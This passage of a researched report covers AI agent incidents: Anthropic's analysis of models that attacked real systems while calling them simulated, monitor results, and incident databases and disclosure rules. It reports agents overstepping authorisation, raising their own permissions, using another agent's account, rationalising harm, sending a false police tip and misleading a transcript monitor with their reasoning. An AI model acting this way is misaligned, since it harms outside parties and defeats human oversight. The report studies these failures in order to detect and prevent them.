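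It also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question described the reply as a private note that operators would not see (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise). When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

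Opus 4.7, by contrast, said that its target was a real company in 89% of answers, but claimed to have authorisation in 75%. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not extend that far. A developer could build this question into the test by requiring an agent to name the source of its permission before it touches any new target.

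Anthropic warns that small changes in wording altered the answers. Contradictory answers show that at least some were unreliable, but not which ones.

### Rerunning the incidents with altered evidence

The researchers got stronger evidence by editing the transcript before a chosen point and running the model forward from there many times. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often.

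| Model | Change to the transcript | Reruns in which it went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| | Hints that the internet was real | About 45% |
| | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| | A record showing that the target was an established business | 67% |
| | A notice from the target that access was not permitted | 23% |
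| | An instruction from the user not to access it | 0% |

Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the hints raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions barely changed. In one rerun, it wrote that the registry looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

The July explanation could still be defended, because a model may write that a target might be real while thinking this very unlikely, and Mythos 5 did stop once the evidence was unambiguous (in 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated registry instead). So its beliefs seem to have had some influence. But whether or not the model was sincere, it was reckless to go ahead unless it was almost certain that the target was real. It should have gone ahead only if it was almost certain that the target was simulated.

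Whether Opus 4.7 had permission affected its behavior much more than whether the company was real. It had already identified the company as real, so further proof made no difference. After the notice, it still browsed or read some data but almost never tried to change anything.

The reruns also undermined the most reassuring part of the July report, that the research model had recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

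Two simple changes had large effects. When Anthropic told the research model that it could quit without penalty if the environment had failed, it quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

These experiments are limited because a Claude model invented the responses to the agent's new actions, and other models graded many of the results. The reruns also began partway through a transcript, so some of the misbehaviour may only have continued what was already in the transcript. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, which depend less on how strict the grader is.

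### Signs from inside the model

Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity with two tools. One describes the activity in sentences, and the other measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated (19%), the first tool's output described the environment as real. The second tool detected activity associated with words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences calling the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

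This is weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. The tool that produces sentences can produce false ones, and the difference in words of doubt is small. The same tool's description of Mythos 5's answers as "building a justification for continuing" may only have summarised the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing. The case for biased reasoning rests mainly on the reruns and the evidence shown out of context.

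### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic ran several monitors, one of them new, over the transcripts of the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a classifier that checks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

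| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cyber classifiers in released models | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Auto mode | Caught (66% of actions blocked) | Caught (55%) | Mostly missed (7%) |
| Review of stored transcripts | Missed (about 1% of actions flagged) | Caught (about 50%) | Caught |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Anthropic built the live monitor after the incidents, to catch this kind of behaviour. The cyber classifiers reacted to the description of a hacking exercise in the opening instructions, before the models had done anything wrong. The classifiers would also have stopped a harmless exercise, so Anthropic does not use them in these tests.

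The transcript review, in which Claude Opus 4.8 reads finished runs, missed an incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was happening in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. Auto mode never receives the agent's explanations, so Mythos 5's claims about a simulation could not mislead it in the same way.

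Reading an agent's reasoning can still help a monitor. The same review caught the research model only because it had noticed the harm it was causing and written about it. A monitor without access to the reasoning would probably have missed that incident, while one with access missed the Mythos 5 incident. Running both versions and investigating whatever either one flags would have caught all three incidents, but with more false alarms.

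The large search could have the same problem, because Claude also reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts there. Claude did find the Mythos 5 incident again, so such reasoning did not always mislead it, but it may have accepted a similar story in a transcript that nobody had read before. Anthropic could check by running the review again with the reasoning removed.

### Why tests before release gave no warning

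Anthropic tests every model for misaligned behaviour before release, but it admits that it had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. The earlier tests did not reveal that a model that behaves well when its task is possible may behave very differently when it isn't.

Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could easily produce the behaviour in simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outside system, in 82% of runs. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

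Those rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often customers give Claude impossible tasks of this kind. The newer models also took harmful actions only when they had written, correctly, that the environment was fake. Good behaviour in one situation did not guarantee good behaviour in another. When Anthropic replayed single decisions from the real incidents, Opus 5 declined to proceed in every rerun of Mythos 5's transcript but in almost no reruns of the research model's transcript.

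The problem also appeared outside hacking exercises. In simulated software and data tasks that were impossible to finish without leaving a sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst performer on these tasks, although its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Sonnet 4.6.

During training, Mythos 5 had already excused reckless or dishonest behaviour in about 0.025% of episodes on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card and reasoned that this was acceptable in a sandbox. No harm resulted because the training surroundings were simulated, but the habit becomes dangerous when the model mistakes a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents.

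Anthropic also had a chance to reduce the problem. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the exercises a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

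A difference within normal variation doesn't show that two versions are equally safe, because noise in the tests can hide a small decline. Anthropic could have run the alignment tests more times before choosing, or added tests of what the removed exercises taught. It says it will not accept this sort of compromise when it trains more powerful models.

### Questions from Congress and a pending outside review

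US Representative Greg Casar led a letter to Anthropic on 10 August asking for the logs and a fuller account. Anthropic replied on 24 August. On 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because it did not include the logs or fully answer most of the questions. He wanted to know, for instance, how often in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container, and whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July.

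Casar also argued that the reply contained no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The company started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, which supports his argument. In July, Anthropic had conceded that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that neither it nor Irregular had known about the misconfiguration.

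Casar quotes Anthropic's August reply as saying that the safeguards in its products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". He objected that nobody outside the company could check this claim without the logs. The September results support the claim for the cyber classifiers but not for auto mode, which mostly failed to block the research model.

He also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth. In the same report, Anthropic answered some of his other complaints by including the results of the reruns and a public copy of the Mythos 5 transcript, but it did not say how often models had left their containers in internal use.

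METR agreed to check Anthropic's explanation independently by investigating all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. It does not appear to have published its findings. Two other METR publications could be mistaken for them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report from August. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

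### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July, five days before Anthropic began its search, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. In the tip, a supposed witness recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched "the description". The page described no suspect, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes.

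The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. It was a near miss, because a false lead could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person.

Anthropic told the police that it discovered the tip on 28 September, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to*. That makes the detection delay 72 days. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, nine days after the discovery. TechRadar attributes the 72-day figure to Anthropic, but it was the police who made the discovery date public. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

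Anthropic found the tip 19 days after reporting the results of its largest search. This does not contradict the September report, which ruled out only cases as severe as the four break-ins. The transcript may not have been among the 481 million, which would mean the search's coverage had another gap. If it was included, the search either missed the tip or ranked it too low to attract attention. Haiku 4.5 was also supposed to be on live websites, so a search for unexpected internet access was not especially likely to flag its activity.

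Haiku 4.5's instructions partly explain the false tip. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, they barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions covers only those its author thought of. Blocking all submissions to outside websites by default, with exceptions, would have stopped the tip even if nobody had foreseen it.

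Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October along with several others. In one, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it. In another, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's online tool and exploited a flaw in the server to finish its calculation. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the company as saying the cases "had minimal real-world impact". Anthropic still cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confidence in the safeguards. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that the company's new checks blocked all of these cases in testing.

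Anthropic was more careful about motives this time. Based on the transcript, it thinks Haiku 4.5 was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. But it says this view may change and that a model's own explanations can't reliably establish its motives. Anthropic could test its interpretation as it tested the earlier ones, by rerunning Haiku 4.5 on a copy of the same page with a notice that detectives read every tip.

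## What public records of agent incidents show and leave out

Two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), collect cases in which AI systems caused harm or controversy. Each entry summarises a case and links to the news reports behind it. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used both to study how agents fail the people around them. Users can learn from such records what kinds of failure to expect from an agent, but not how often.

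### How Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents

On 17 June 2026, the two repositories held 3,754 records. To find the ones involving agents, the researchers checked more than 400 product names, settled on 98 agent products and retrieved the incidents linked to each. They also took every record tagged "agentic" and searched titles for "agent" and "bot". This gave them 979 records, or 950 without duplicates.

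They then read the news reports behind each candidate and excluded 255. In 135 the system was not an agent, in 52 it had caused no failure or harm, and in 68 the harm did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it. A dispute over training data, for example, did not count.

The 695 incidents date from 2016 to 2026 and fit a broad definition of an agent, which includes chatbots, smart speakers and a car on Autopilot as well as coding agents. In 453 of them (65%), autonomy was low, meaning a person took part in each thing the system did. In the other 242 (35%), the agent led the work, and the person only delegated it, approved proposals or watched. The second group more closely resembles a coding agent on auto-approve.

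### The 12 failure modes

Wang and colleagues sorted the breakdowns into 12 modes, grouped by the stage at which a user meets them. The last two columns of the table convert their counts into shares of each autonomy group. The shares add up to more than 100% because one incident can involve several modes.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
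| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 14% | 10% |
| | Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 41% | 17% |
| | Limited visibility | Users can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 4% | 8% |
| | Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 10% | 15% |
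| | Boundary violation | The agent does or accesses more than the user thought they had delegated | 38% | 38% |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 25% | 16% |
| | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to stop it | 1% | 22% |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent and can't | 6% | 7% |
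| | No effective repair | Nobody can undo the action or put it right | 5% | 8% |
| Over time | Behavioural drift | The agent moves away from its role or from what the user wants | 9% | 5% |
| | Overextended authority | Permission given for one purpose carries over to others | 4% | 12% |
| | Unhealthy dependency | Users lean on the agent for support, judgement or supervision | 11% | 2% |

Boundary violations make up the same share of both groups. In relative terms, the groups differ most in the time available to react. 54 of the 60 incidents with no chance to intervene in time involved high autonomy.

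The type of failure also varied with autonomy. At low autonomy, the problem was usually a statement that needed correcting. For example, Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the statement reappeared three days after its removal. At high autonomy, the agent had more often changed someone's files, accounts or reputation in ways that a correction could not reverse.

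The researchers warn against reading the shares as rates in real use, because the records include only incidents that someone publicised. High-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so some of the contrast may come from comparing older products with newer ones.

Every failure mode appears at both levels of autonomy, so Wang and colleagues argue that lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure more than whether one occurs. The evidence for this is weak. They derived the modes from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases, which they acknowledge made them less likely to need a separate mode for high autonomy. A mode can also appear at both levels but be far more common at one. Keeping a person involved in each step might well prevent many of the failures that nobody had time to stop, if that person reads what they approve.

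### Failures that bear on misplaced trust

Some users didn't know what their agent could access or do. Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to their location, then named the nearest McDonald's. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. The harm was trivial, but the same misunderstanding about a company's payment account could cause severe harm. An agent can also inherit permissions, as Kiro did from an engineer.

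In other cases the user had no time to react. Someone sent a financial services firm's agent a request that sounded like routine administration, and the agent exported 45,000 customer records. The export needed no approval, and the firm's log recorded it only after the data had left.

Some actions could not be undone. Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed a member from a waiting list and could not restore their place. The member had no connection with the agent or its user.

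The clearest case of lapsed supervision is a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The driver had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip the system was engaged for 37 of 41 minutes, and he had his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. Driver assistance differs greatly from a coding agent, but months of uneventful use weakened the driver's supervision, and users who auto-approve an agent's actions should worry about the same effect. Wang and colleagues list a record of uneventful operation among four safeguards that people rely on too much, along with a lower autonomy level, an approval step and safety tests of the model.

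Only 5 of the 54 dependency incidents involved high autonomy, but this is poor evidence that lapsed supervision is rare among agents' users. The Tesla record happens to include the seconds of supervision. A news report about a deleted database seldom includes how many prompts the user had approved unread. According to Wang and colleagues, neither repository has a field for any of the following:

- the agent's level of autonomy
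- the number of actions between the last human input and the harm
- whether a checkpoint existed
- whether anyone could undo the outcome
- who bore the harm

The first three would be the most useful for detecting misplaced trust, because they describe how much the user had left to the agent.

### Incidents missing from the repositories

The AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database often hold different cases. Wang and colleagues compared 20 incidents from the first and 16 from the second, all with "agent" in the title. Only six of the 30 distinct incidents (20%) appeared in both.

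The overlap between the two repositories can be used to estimate how many incidents both missed, much as biologists estimate how many animals they haven't caught. AIAAIC has 6 (38%) of the other repository's 16 incidents. If the two had collected their cases independently, AIAAIC would also have about 38% of all such incidents, so its 20 cases would imply a total of about 53, of which 23 are in neither repository. But both rely on news coverage, so they tend to find the same prominent cases and miss the same obscure ones, which makes 53 too low. Any incidents that appear in both repositories but have "agent" in only one of the titles would push the estimate up. With so few cases, the estimate is very rough.

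The researchers removed only 29 duplicates from the main search, though an overlap of 20% would have meant about 160. Incidents with "agent" in the title may get more coverage than others, or the search may have found many incidents in just one of the repositories that held them. The 695 may also still include some events twice.

The search also missed relevant records. When the researchers read a random 280 of the 2,775 records they had set aside, 23 (8.2%) belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 228 incidents in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 150 to 330, so the search probably found about three quarters of the relevant ones. All 23 fitted the existing modes, so the list of modes is more dependable than the counts.

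Failures that companies keep to themselves are probably a larger gap. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), a press release about a survey of IT and security leaders, reports that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of organisations. At 29%, this measurably affected the business, and another 36% caught a near miss before it did damage. The first sign came from a customer or outside partner at only about 4%, so outsiders would seldom have been able to report the rest. Cequence sells protection for agents and benefits from alarming answers. But even if its figures are several times too high, public records contain only a small part of the failures companies know about.

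Records also depend on how much a developer publishes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests, and staff or representatives of two companies anonymously shared another 2. The remaining 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. This difference doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often than OpenAI's, and ranking developers by such counts would penalise those that search hardest and publish most. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

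### Why more reports don't mean a higher failure rate

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = sessions × failure rate × share of failures recorded

Suppose the number of recorded incidents quadruples in a year. If the number of agent sessions doubled and the share of failures recorded stayed the same, the failure rate per session doubled. If sessions quadrupled and that share stayed the same, the rate didn't change. If sessions quadrupled and people also became twice as likely to report a failure, the rate halved. Public repositories provide only the number of recorded incidents, so readers can't use them to tell which of these happened.

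Calculating a failure rate requires the number of agent sessions, which public records lack but developers have for their own products. If developers published this number each month, separately for manual approval and auto-approve, outsiders could at least correct for growth in use. The share of failures that become public is harder to estimate. A developer could search its transcripts for one kind of failure, such as a deleted database, and count how many of those cases had also become public.

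Surveys of companies also don't show how often agents cause incidents. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Trellix in which 95% of 600 security chiefs linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past year. That figure is a share of companies, and a company that runs 10,000 sessions a year has about a 95% chance of at least one incident even if only one session in 3,300 causes one. The survey also counted any linked incident, however minor, so it doesn't measure severe failures.

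### Transcripts that users post online

Users sometimes post screenshots of an agent's misbehaviour within minutes, long before any news report. Lemkin's complaints about Replit became public this way. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) systematically searched the social network X for such posts. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the UK AI Security Institute funded the project.

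The search covered scheming and related behaviour. The second category is wide enough to include a single action against the user's intentions, even if the agent concealed nothing.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Collect posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mention AI, contain a word for scheming or shock, and include an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| Have a cheap model discard posts that are clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
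| Have Claude Opus 4.6 score the evidence from 0 to 9, and keep scores of 5 or more | 895 posts |
| Merge posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

A post scores 5 if it contains clear evidence and an ordinary mistake is a less plausible explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is somewhat doubtful. Three quarters of the incidents (516) scored 5, and only one scored 8. In that incident, a maintainer of a popular software library rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post shaming him.

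Two experts graded 52 posts to check the scoring. Claude agreed with their consensus slightly more than they agreed with each other. But the researchers chose those posts to include examples of each behaviour, so the check can't measure false alarms among 183,420 mostly irrelevant posts. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in 400, about half of the 895 would be false alarms. Reading a random sample of the 895 and contacting the people who posted them would give a better estimate.

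Authenticity is another problem, since anyone can doctor a screenshot. Links to a shared chat are much harder to fake, but they rarely cover agents that work in a command line. The researchers told Claude to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and implausible claims, and they accept that some inauthentic reports may remain.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold. More complaining therefore doesn't fully explain the increase. But the comparison doesn't correct for the rapid growth in the use of agents. OpenClaw came out during the search, and Claude Code's user base doubled. People who switch from a chatbot to a coding agent give it more chances to do something unwanted, and they can post a better record of it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues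 say they have no denominator and can't determine whether models became more likely to misbehave.

Most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse, though exceptions include an agent that deleted a whole production system holding two and a half years of students' work. The harmless cases may be more useful as early warnings. OpenAI's Codex, running in read-only mode, noted the restriction in its reasoning, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. An agent built on Google's Gemini edited a configuration file to give itself write access. Another agent lost its access to a chat service and kept using the service through a second agent's account. A journalist would probably ignore all three cases, but they should prompt a user to check what else an agent can access.

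Few of these cases get into the repositories. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the AI Incident Database. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs another monitor, which combined all of their incidents into one entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents but would also normally count as one incident. Incident totals are a poor measure of danger when they give an unwanted purchase of eggs the same weight as that attack or the whole set of cases in the OECD entry.

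### Slow and incomplete disclosures

Companies that disclose an incident often take months to do so and leave out what other users would need. Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of harmful actions by agents that their operators did not intend. By 30 October 2026, the ledger listed 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days.

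The true median delay before disclosure is probably longer, because a ledger can contain only incidents that someone has already disclosed. The October edition could include an agent's action from August 2026 only if it was disclosed in less than three months, so slower disclosures from that month are missing. Incidents that stay secret never enter the calculation. The delays also vary widely. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack 10 days after the first break-in, but Anthropic's January break-in took more than seven months to become public.

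Only 12% of the disclosures Manifold included, or about seven, named the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the cause. Without these details, users can't tell whether they are running the agent that failed or whether their own setup has the same weakness. The figures depend on which incidents Manifold included and what it counted as a full explanation, and they call for caution because Manifold is a vendor with an interest in the subject. However, anyone can easily check whether a disclosure gives the version number.

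CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, is a partial model for better disclosure. It gives each flaw an identifier and a description. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that CVE isn't a perfect fit for agents but is a useful reference. He would also often warn a product's users before telling the public. An agent's failure is harder to catalogue than a flaw in a program because it may depend on the combination of prompt, permissions and model, and may not recur on the next run. An entry would have to describe all three and, ideally, how often the failure recurred in tests.

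### The warning that a record can give

A single well-described incident can be a warning even when nobody knows how often such failures happen, because it proves that the failure is possible. Replit's deletion of a live database was public nine months before the one at PocketOS. Anyone who had read about it could have asked whether their own agent could reach live data and whether anything stronger than a written rule protected that data.

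Wang and colleagues suggest that before releasing a feature, product teams go through the 12 modes and ask what users will be able to see, limit, stop in time and undo. If Operator had been able to report prices but not to pay, the journalist who asked about eggs would have received only a list of prices.

The quality of a review of public incident records depends on the cases in them. Repositories could improve their collections by accepting near misses, labeled separately so that they don't inflate the count of harmful incidents. A user who stopped an agent from deleting a backup could then report the agent's version, its permissions and how many actions it had taken without the user seeing them. That report would be more useful to the next user than another account of a deleted database that lacks those details.

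## Rules for detecting and reporting agent incidents

Companies largely decided for themselves when to disclose the incidents now in public records and how much to reveal. Governments have begun to set rules for disclosure. The most detailed US guidance is voluntary, while the binding laws in California, New York and the European Union mostly concern much more serious harm than the deletion of a database.

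### The US guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA), and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the document the most detailed federal guidance on securing the environments where developers test models.

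In the title of NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence. An executive order requires federal agencies to use the new term in place of the old one, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA particularly had in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face fit that description, but a company whose programmers use Claude Code is only marginally part of the intended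 audience.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. Those limits may define the scope of the task or keep humans in charge of it, and they can be implicit. A control incident doesn't require harm to anyone outside, so an agent that switches off its own monitor has already caused one. A near miss is an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

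Under this definition, some cases that caused no damage count as incidents. The agencies would probably count the British test in which a maintainer refused an agent's harmful code, because their examples include unauthorised contact with outsiders.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. If an attacker uses hidden text on a web page to make an agent delete files (prompt injection), the agencies treat the deletion as instructed, so it is not the primary cause of a control incident. The deletion may still be a cybersecurity incident, for which older rules exist. But responders need to know the cause to choose between the two categories, and they may not know it on the first day.

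The definition is also unclear about commands that users approve without reading. If an agent proposes a deletion that nobody asked for and the user clicks "approve", one could argue that the operator directed it. That reading would exclude many failures caused by misplaced trust, including most of the failures that Anthropic's paid testers would have let through if the planted commands had been real.

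### What to monitor, and what to do after an alert

Before an agent starts work, the agencies want its operator to limit its access to what the task requires, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and prevent it from communicating outside intended channels. Operators should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. OpenAI's shared download server, where supposedly isolated agents left each other messages, would have failed the network and communication requirements.

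Monitoring should then cover four layers, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a summary by lawyers:

- **Model:** what the agent reasons and writes.
- **Harness:** the software that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls.
- **Host:** the machine, with its files and running programs.
- **Network:** the connections the agent makes to other systems.

One layer of monitoring can reveal errors in another. For example, Mythos 5's reasoning led a monitor to wrongly accept that the internet was simulated, but the network records would have shown connections to real outside addresses.

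Operators should also prevent agents from accessing the monitors and their logs, and attack the monitors to find weaknesses. They could also place canaries, which are decoys that trigger an alert when an agent goes beyond its intended limits. For example, a company could leave a fake access token in a file unrelated to the task. If PocketOS had done this, and its agent had found the fake token first, an alert could have revealed that the agent was borrowing credentials before it reached a real one.

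After an alert, the operator should automatically stop the affected run and pause similar agents. It should also preserve the model, its environment and tamper-proof logs that include the actions a safeguard rejected. These rejected actions are the main record of near misses, but they are easy to discard because they did no harm.

People should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not meet the second condition, because one of the attacking models classified the agents' motives.

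Before restarting the system, the operator should rebuild it from a clean copy and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. If the incident happened during training, the repair must not teach the model to hide similar behaviour, as OpenAI's earlier experiment with penalising bad thoughts did.

The last three practices concern reporting. The operator should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if the agent only passed through them on the way to its target. The operator should also meet any legal duty to report, then voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. National Law Review adds that voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. An ordinary report of a computer break-in describes the damaged system and may barely mention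 the agent's behaviour.

### Whether the guidance neglects outsiders and credentials

In the TechRadar opinion piece, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that the guidance leaves victims exposed. He counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the guidance's main audience.

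The text supports only part of this criticism. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to give affected third parties a way to report incidents, and they devote an entire practice to coordinating with those parties. They also ask developers to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders. The executive acknowledges that developers are told to notify victims, but the guidance lacks a list of steps for the victim. His piece supplies one, which includes revoking access that the agent obtained, because the agencies ask developers to revoke only the credentials they control.

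A reporting channel is also of limited use to a victim that doesn't know whose agent attacked it. Hugging Face didn't know for several days. It would have had to contact every developer that might be responsible, whereas a single national contact point could pass the evidence to all of them.

The criticism about credentials is stronger. The four monitoring layers do not include the records of accounts, access tokens and permissions, which show whose authority an agent acted under. The guidance covers credentials elsewhere, as something to limit before an incident and revoke after one. But an operator could monitor all four layers and still not notice that an agent had begun using another employee's account.

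These records are also hard for an agent to alter, because the service that receives a command usually writes them. But they are not enough by themselves. Participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that conventional monitoring of networks, machines and accounts may miss prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also discussed closer control of the accounts and permissions that agents use.

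NIST may fill some of these gaps. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to update its general guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The guide is for organisations of every kind, so the new part could cover companies that use agents but don't build them.

### Who has to report, and when

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

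| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies' guidance (voluntary) | Mainly organisations that train or test capable agents | Control incident or near miss | None that binds | Affected parties, NIST and the NSA |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case |
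| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | The state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Provider of the model | Serious incident | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice) | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
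| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Provider of the system | Serious incident | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |
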